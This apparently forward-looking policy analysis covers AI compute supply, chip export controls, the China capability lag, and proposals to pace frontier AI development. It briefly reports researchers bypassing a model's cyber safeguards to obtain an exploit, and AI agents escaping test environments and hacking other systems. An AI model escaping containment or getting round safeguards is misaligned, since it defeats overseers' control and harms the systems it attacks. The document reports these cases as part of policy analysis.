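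Packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, from roughly 14,500 to 37,500 wafers a month, and 1.9-fold in 2025, to 70,000. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which quotes an executive at the memory maker Micron calling it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years. The Washington think tank CNAS concluded in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on new compute, and that adding manufacturing capacity would take years.

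Spare logic capacity will eventually run out too. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total production stayed flat, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. TSMC's expansion pushes that date back, while competition from phone makers will bring it forward. Logic could still go from the loosest limit to the tightest within a few years, and relieving it would require new plants. Even upgrading an old plant takes about two years, because lithography machines and other equipment take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

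### Electricity and local opposition

More efficient chips haven't eased the demand for power. The computation a chip does per watt improves by about 40% a year, but computation per dollar improves at roughly the same rate. A dollar's worth of AI chips therefore draws about as much power as it used to, and doubling the spending doubles the power needed. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double digits" of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI is planning for growth to slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and chips that arrive before the electricity is available sit in warehouses.

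Many Americans also don't want data centres built. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) counts 40 defeats for data centres in local votes across ten states in November. Voters worried about electricity bills and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments against very large data centres, and all ten passed them, several with at least 70% of the vote.

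A developer blocked by a town's ban can usually try another town, which delays the project but doesn't necessarily reduce capacity. Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for a pause on new data centres. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after data centres' effect on bills became a campaign issue. Of the three states, Texas and Georgia matter most because developers are building heavily in both.

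None of this is likely to reduce compute in 2027. If a state stopped issuing permits for a year but let existing projects continue, the shortfall would appear two or three years later, when the blocked sites would have opened. The governors-elect could also settle for less than they campaigned on. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa asked for a moratorium that would last only until the legislature could pass restrictions.

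### What rental prices show

Rents for AI chips react faster than construction does, so they are a useful measure of scarcity. They rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. That month, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year.

In November, rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10%, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reportedly cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply,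 and a few days later the publication reported that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply rather than weak demand. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for one- to three-year leases, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts. About 300 megawatts more became available because new American export rules affected foreign tenants. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling only for clusters that had fewer than 5,000 chips and no fast network, and were still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. Musk has compute to sell, so he has an interest in saying this. But SpaceX was publicly looking for GB300s to rent, and would consider only chips that were already powered and running.

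Some servers are unsold while large working clusters are scarce, which suggests that power, buildings and networking now limit compute growth more than chips do. Even the lower rents are too high to suggest a glut. At $10 an hour, a chip rented all year brings in about $88,000, while an H100, a much weaker chip, cost $34,000 at launch.

A queue of buyers protects chip production in a crash. If customers want 150 chips for every 100 that manufacturers can deliver, demand can fall by a third before production falls. Based on the November figures, the queue for small clusters appears to have shortened, so production has less of that protection left.

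SemiAnalysis also expects worldwide spending on AI chips to fall by 28% in 2028, to $758 billion, according to 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). If chips keep getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, the computing power added in 2028 would be 0.72 × 1.3 ≈ 0.94 times that added in 2027. A world stock that grew 2.6-fold in 2027 would then grow only about 1.6-fold in 2028. This is one firm's forecast, two years ahead, and the industry has repeatedly outgrown predictions. But if it is right, compute growth would slow as much in the baseline case as it would after a serious shock.

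### How fast supply is growing

There was little sign of such a slowdown in 2026. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year, though Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* suggests slower growth ahead.

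The capacity to run AI agents is growing even faster, rising 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute rose 2.6-fold. An agent working on a long task builds up a long record of what it has read and done, and the chip has to reread that record from memory for each new piece of text. Faster memory and better links between chips therefore help agents more than extra arithmetic does. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, for example, holds about 54% more memory than a GB200 rack. This growth supports the software view, because AI systems that do research are agents and need this kind of capacity. The extra capacity helps much less with large training runs.

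Epoch AI's projections to 2030 have so far somewhat underestimated supply. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's installed compute would grow 2.3-fold a year, and the latest figure is 2.6-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to 64-fold and 119-fold growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Capital spending by the big cloud companies was on its projected path in June. The projection for training runs, four- to fivefold growth a year, is harder to check because there has been little public data on the compute behind closed models since early 2025.

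Growth has nevertheless slowed from its peak. Epoch AI reported in October that the compute manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### What more money can buy within a year

| Limit | What money can do within a year | What takes longer |
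|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Outbid phone makers for wafers | New plants: 4–5 years |
| Packaging and memory | Pay for some expansion, as in 2025 | Major plant upgrades: about 2 years |
| Data centres | Speed up construction, or take over another company's site | Most gigawatt sites: 2 years or more |
| Electricity | Buy sites that already have power | New power plants: 2–6 years |
| Local permission | Move to another town | Waiting out a statewide pause |

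Several of the quick remedies move capacity between companies without adding to the world's total. The slower remedies add to it, but only if someone started paying for them years earlier. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that part of the roughly $600 billion the big cloud companies were spending pays for compute that comes online the same year, and much of the rest prepares for later years. Part of the slowdown from a spending cut in 2027 would therefore come around the end of the decade.

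### What would settle it

Outsiders can check the lead-time argument, because companies announce when they start building large sites and satellite images show when they finish. If sites ten times as large as today's open as quickly after funding as today's did, Edelman and Ho are wrong about the main cause of a slowdown. If each such increase in size adds close to a year, growth will slow even while investors stay eager. An earlier test will be possible once Nvidia ships Rubin in volume. If quarterly additions of compute are still slowing then, a lull between chip generations could no longer explain the slowdown.

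## What export controls have done to American and Chinese AI

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. If those companies have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips, that supports the software view, because better methods would seem able to replace hardware. The compute view gains support if they have fallen behind, or have kept up only by using American chips and copying American models.

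### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The tighter rules required a licence to ship controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China.

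Policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20 in April and relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The revision also limited shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States.

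China's government then limited the trade more than the American government did. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China held back most imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those chips have about two-thirds of the rated computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is expected to make this year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

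The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could legally use chips it couldn't import by renting them in a third country. Sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out at only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers those countries unusually likely to pass chips on.

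China has retaliated with controls on materials. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium from 2023 and announced much broader limits on rare earths in October 2025. Under a truce that autumn, it suspended the new limits and agreed to license exports of these materials to American users. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. The US suspension is scheduled to end on 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

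### The compute gap

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China, but a change in method could explain the difference. Neither figure probably includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

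The gap between individual sites can be wider. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August and 104,000 once another building opens, probably in late December. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000, so the 7% seems to include the new building. Horinger also gets less than a third as much computing power from each megawatt, because its chips are weaker. It cost about $6.4 billion, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter.

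The capacity of the world's largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, so a site with 7% of that capacity is about 27 months behind. This fits history fairly well, since the first American cluster of about 100,000 H100s, xAI's original Colossus, came online in the second half of 2024.

Huawei isn't catching up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia sells the equivalent of 23 million. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory. China's memory makers produce little of it, and about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Export controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China, so its chip plants will probably make much less dense circuits than TSMC until at least 2030. These comparisons may overstate Huawei's position, because its less mature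 software gets less out of each chip.

### The capability gap

Most estimates of China's lag measure how far open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones, by counting the months since a closed model first reached the same score. Two of the estimates below come from indexes that combine many tests, one from Epoch AI and the other from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* The other two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

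| Measure | Open-weight models' lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, best open model of mid-2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. The four-month lag on the ECI is a gap of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the index's average pace since September 2024. The lag is only four months because the frontier has recently advanced faster, or in larger jumps.

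The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found a clear gap. In September 2025 it reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model. The agency has an interest in the result, and all the models it compared are now old.

The strongest Chinese models this autumn are probably Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) shows Kimi K3.1 Pro leading the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. In *Prediction*, Dborin had extrapolated the shrinking lag and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but none did. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max rivals the best American models, but it hasn't released the model's weights, so comparisons of open-weight models leave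 it out and could overstate China's lag.

### Why the capability gap is only months

China has a seventh of America's compute and its sites are more than two years behind, but its models are less than a year behind. The formula of Whitfill and colleagues makes this less surprising. In it, time horizons grow with effective compute raised to the power 0.454, so a laboratory with a seventh of the leader's training compute and the same algorithms would have a horizon 2.4 times shorter. If it also had to find its own algorithms with a seventh of the experiment compute, the horizon would be 5.6 times shorter. The table converts these ratios into months.

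| | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithms as the leader | 5 months | 9 months |
| Only its own algorithms | 10 months | 17 months |

The calculation assumes that the best Chinese laboratory has a seventh of the compute of the best American one, which could be far from the true ratio. Still, the measured lags are mostly closer to the top row. A short lag is therefore consistent with the compute view if Chinese laboratories can get algorithms almost as good as the leader's without running all the experiments.

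Scarcity may have made Chinese researchers more efficient, in which case they should keep up even without access to American models. China also has enough chips for large training runs. A frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips, so China could match one with about a quarter of its share, though its chips are spread across many companies and are weaker on average. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. But if Chinese laboratories had better ideas than American ones, they should occasionally have taken the lead, and open models have never been less than 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

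That pattern fits somewhat better with the idea that Chinese companies learn from American models. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training on a stronger model's answers can improve a model as much as using about ten times the training compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If learning from American models were the main explanation, Chinese models would approach the frontier without passing it, and would fall further behind whenever American companies kept their best models private. Learning from published research would have a similar effect, so the lag alone isn't enough to tell how much Chinese companies copy.

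Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on indictments and reports of missing chips with another based on dealers' sales inside China. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. SemiAnalysis puts the smuggled total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be between 1 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on how new the chips are.

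Yet by the same formula, losing a third of its compute would set China back only one or two months if horizons double every four months. The loss might be larger, because smuggled chips include Nvidia's Blackwells, which are much better than anything Huawei makes. For some laboratories, rented chips could matter more than smuggled ones, because laboratories can legally use rented chips in large clusters. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, almost twice the cost of Horinger. If access to rented chips has kept the lag short, the lag should grow once the rule takes full effect.

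Benchmarks also explain part of the puzzle. If followers optimize their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, they should lag further behind on private ones, whose questions are secret, and they do, by about four months. The researcher Nathan Lambert also finds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, and by that measure China is most of a year behind.

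The controls may also not have had their full effect yet. Chinese companies imported Nvidia chips legally for years, and Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI's calculations assume that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign parts this year. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and added only Huawei's 880,000 in 2026, its stock would grow 1.4-fold. With the world's stock growing about 2.6-fold, China's share would fall from 10% to between 5% and 6%. Imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers will make the real fall smaller.

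If the controls work with a delay, the lag should lengthen over the next few years. There are slight signs of this already. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at 3 months and 7 points on the ECI, compared with 4 months and 8 points since January, but such a small change could be chance. Tunguz, an investor, attributes a jump by closed models in 2026 partly to the first models trained on Blackwell chips. Lambert, by contrast, was surprised that the compute gap hadn't produced a growing capability gap by mid-2026.

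Shared methods and benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' abilities seem to explain most of why the lag behind American models looks so short. Smuggled and rented chips also helped, but probably less than you would expect from how many there were. The argument that export controls have a delayed effect depends mainly on forecasts of chip production.

### Whether the controls slow China

Supporters of the controls can point to the chips China would have bought without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Controls on machinery and memory make it hard for China to replace those chips. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten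 times China's usable domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Opponents argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. According to Geopolitechs, once customers get used to domestic suppliers and developers get used to domestic software, they may never return to Nvidia. It also cites reports that Huawei was building three chip plants and that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, planned to double some of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least in rated performance. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

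Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different periods. The controls have reduced China's compute so far, because the extra domestic production is far too small to replace the missing imports. They could still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. But China wanted that industry well before 2022, and its refusal of most of the H200s suggests that it would have protected Huawei to some extent even without the controls.

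Having less compute has probably slowed the progress of Chinese models too, though only by months so far. Lower revenue also contributes to the lag. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, which leaves them less to invest. The two causes are hard to separate because a company short of chips can't serve as many customers, which reduces its revenue.

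### The effect on the American frontier

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him as calling such a move "a disservice to our country". Lost sales could slow American AI if they left Nvidia with less money for research or left chip plants with too little demand to justify expansion.

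There is little sign of either while chips are scarce. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's last reported quarter equals about 1% of the four largest American cloud companies' capital spending over a similar period. Those sales might have been much larger without restrictions by both governments. But for most of 2026 American buyers wanted more chips than the industry could make, so a chip that China didn't get could go to an American laboratory. The January rule required exporters to show that sales to China wouldn't take manufacturing capacity from American customers.

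In a crash, the loss of the Chinese market would matter more. If American orders fell by a third, Chinese demand could keep the plants running and help pay for the next generation of chips, but the controls would prevent that. Chinese limits on rare earths or gallium could also raise costs for chipmakers that supply American laboratories.

Rivalry may have a larger effect than sales, but it is much harder to measure. When a competitor is a few months behind, an American company has little time to earn money from a new model before a cheaper one matches it, which is a reason to train the next model quickly. Close competition also makes governments reluctant to slow their own laboratories. But cheap Chinese models take revenue that American companies could have spent on compute. If controls widened the gap, American laboratories would face less pressure from China and have more money to spend,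 and it isn't obvious which would affect their pace more. American laboratories also compete intensely with one another, so the frontier would probably keep moving fast even if China fell well behind.

### What a follower can show about a leader

Chinese laboratories know which methods have worked elsewhere. If a leader has to test 20 ideas to find one that works, and a follower needs only two attempts to reproduce it, the follower gets the same improvement with a tenth of the experiments. China's record is good evidence that a company can reach a known level of capability with much less compute than the first company needed, but poor evidence that the first company could have got there with so few chips. It is also a poor guide to how fast AI would advance if a shock left every country with China's compute, because there would be no leader to copy.

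China's short lag is weak evidence of how AI would fare if a long investment slump slowed or stopped the growth of compute everywhere. A country whose compute is always a seventh of the leader's, but grows just as fast, stays a roughly constant number of months behind. In a slump, compute would grow more slowly, and AI would fall further behind its earlier trend every year. China will be a better test if it has to depend on its own chips, because its compute may then grow more slowly than the American frontier's.

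### What would settle it

Data centres that served Chinese customers before the November rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run finished models abroad. The year after the deadline should be a useful test of whether Chinese progress has depended on rented chips. If it has, the companies that relied on them most should fall behind their domestic rivals on private benchmarks. If all Chinese laboratories lose ground gradually through 2028, scarce domestic chips would be the more likely cause.

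Researchers could estimate how much Chinese companies learn from American models by testing how well Chinese models match two sets of abilities: those American laboratories have released and those they have withheld for a year or more. If a Chinese model matched the withheld abilities, its developer would have relied little on copying. If the developer had also trained it entirely on Chinese chips, that would be strong evidence for the software view.

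## Whether governments can slow frontier development

Governments could delay advanced AI by forbidding some of the work, but the length of the delay is disputed. If progress stalled after a law restricted training runs or research chips, that would support the view that progress depends mainly on compute. If companies kept advancing by finding better algorithms for the chips they could still use, that would support the view that it depends mainly on software. If products kept improving for a year without newly trained models, that would support the view that existing models have much unused ability. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, like those of the AI Futures Project, would need a large correction only if progress stalled.

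### Where a rule can act

| What the rule limits | Example | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The American order on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Train, do research and use the model internally |
| Training | A ban on training models above a set capability | Do research and get more out of existing models |
| Compute | A cap on the share of chips used for research | Find better uses for the remaining chips |
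| Research | A wait before a new model may help build the next one | Continue with people and older models |

Chip export rules limit compute abroad, but the US government has so far used force against its own laboratories only over release.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

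Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described running a script that queried Fable 5 once a minute. The last successful reply came just before 9:58 p.m.

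The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing special, because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the government's testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

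According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them.

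### What the order changed

The order disrupted customers' work immediately. Axios' *Scoop* describes automated work stopping mid-task and companies rushing to switch to rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Many customers could also fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

The effect on revenue is hard to see. All 19 days fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was about 144% higher than in the first, according to its stock market filing. Revenue might have grown faster without the order, but several subscription plans included Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, so part of the lost use would have brought in little money.

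Later releases don't show a long delay either. The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. That preview began on 26 June, and the wider release followed in July. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks later. Nobody outside the companies knows what dates they had planned, so a delay of a few weeks could have gone unnoticed.

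Under the order, Anthropic could still train models, and its American staff could still use the ones it had. The clause covering foreign employees was the most likely to slow research, but Anthropic hasn't published any estimate of the work it lost. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and that finding covers a period that includes the shutdown.

A short release ban therefore does little to slow capability progress. It can even free some chips for research, because the company no longer needs them to serve the banned model. A year-long ban would slow progress more, because Anthropic would lose its best product, which would soon limit what it could afford to train. Investors would also have to account for the risk that the government could switch off a company's models at will, which Bove saw as a threat to Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

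The case also shows how little officials wanted to slow frontier development. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped to see Fable back in general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### Vetting in the United States

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research. OpenAI complained during the GPT-5.6 preview that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default. Both companies wanted fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

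OpenAI has proposed a mandatory evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before each frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and testing usually took that long, the rule would delay each release by up to a month. It wouldn't lengthen the time between releases, because the next model would already be in training during the evaluation.

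The latest federal step is even less demanding. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

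### The European Union's powers

European law grants broader formal powers. The Next Web reports that, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The main visible result so far is a set of questions to Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

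Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so it would not cover such testing. If they are right, the Commission can keep a finished model out of Europe but has little control over how a laboratory in California develops it. A fine alone would barely slow a large company. At Anthropic's October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, or three weeks of its compute spending. Losing European customers would cost far more, so restricting market access gives the Commission more influence than fines do.

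### From a letter to draft rules

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed it. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown yet. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means of doing it together don't exist.

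Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September. His Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's.
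- A company would have to wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds would need matching gains in safety before training or deployment could go ahead.

The last three words of the second principle matter most for timelines because they would let a regulator stop progress before there was a product to ban. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

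Anthropic has begun to apply weaker limits to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, and it has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, it has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

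### How much a waiting period would slow progress

If a company produces a new generation of models every 183 days and a law adds a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, each cycle would last 258 days, or 41% longer, if all work stopped during the wait. But the proposal only stops the company from using its newest model for research. Its staff could keep using the previous model, so they would lose only the difference in speed between the two.

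| Rule | Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old one | Length of cycle in days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Any | 183 | None |
| 75 days, all work stops | Any | 258 | 41% |
| 75 days, research continues | 2 times | 221 | 20% |
| 75 days, research continues | 1.3 times | 200 | 9% |
| 14 days, research continues | 1.3 times | 186 | 2% |

In the fourth row, for example, 75 days of work with the old model produce as much as 75 / 1.3 ≈ 58 days with the new one, so the laboratory loses about 17 days. A wait therefore does little to slow progress today, while each new model helps research only slightly more than the last. It does much more once AI does most of the research, which makes it a more promising way to weaken the loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

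The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculated that even if all work stopped during each wait, the total delay over six more generations of models would be only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continued as in the last row of the table, the total would be about 19 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally. The company's six-week delay to pretraining may well have a larger effect than its waiting period, although staff can keep looking for better algorithms during those six weeks.

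### Rules on compute and research

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed proposals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes four measures, starting with the simplest.

The first is a temporary pause, in which the government would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Lifland and colleagues concede that a company could prepare by generating training data in advance, and that people would still find ways to run models more efficiently.

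The second would let some development continue. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for work on capabilities. Publication removes the need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that disguised capability work as safety research would pay for work its rivals could use. Lifland and colleagues still assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capability work.

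OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so an effective 10% limit would cut its research compute fivefold. By Kwa's rule for research speed, this would roughly halve the pace of research if labour stayed the same. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because AI systems that do research also run on the restricted chips and the biggest training runs would have to shrink.

As an alternative to the second measure, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Like Amodei's wait, this would have little effect at first and much more as research became automated. Under the fourth measure, outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the law would limit that risk to, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues like this one best in principle because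 it would let companies advance whenever they could show that doing so was safe. But it would depend on subjective estimates that companies would lobby over and a hostile government could abuse.

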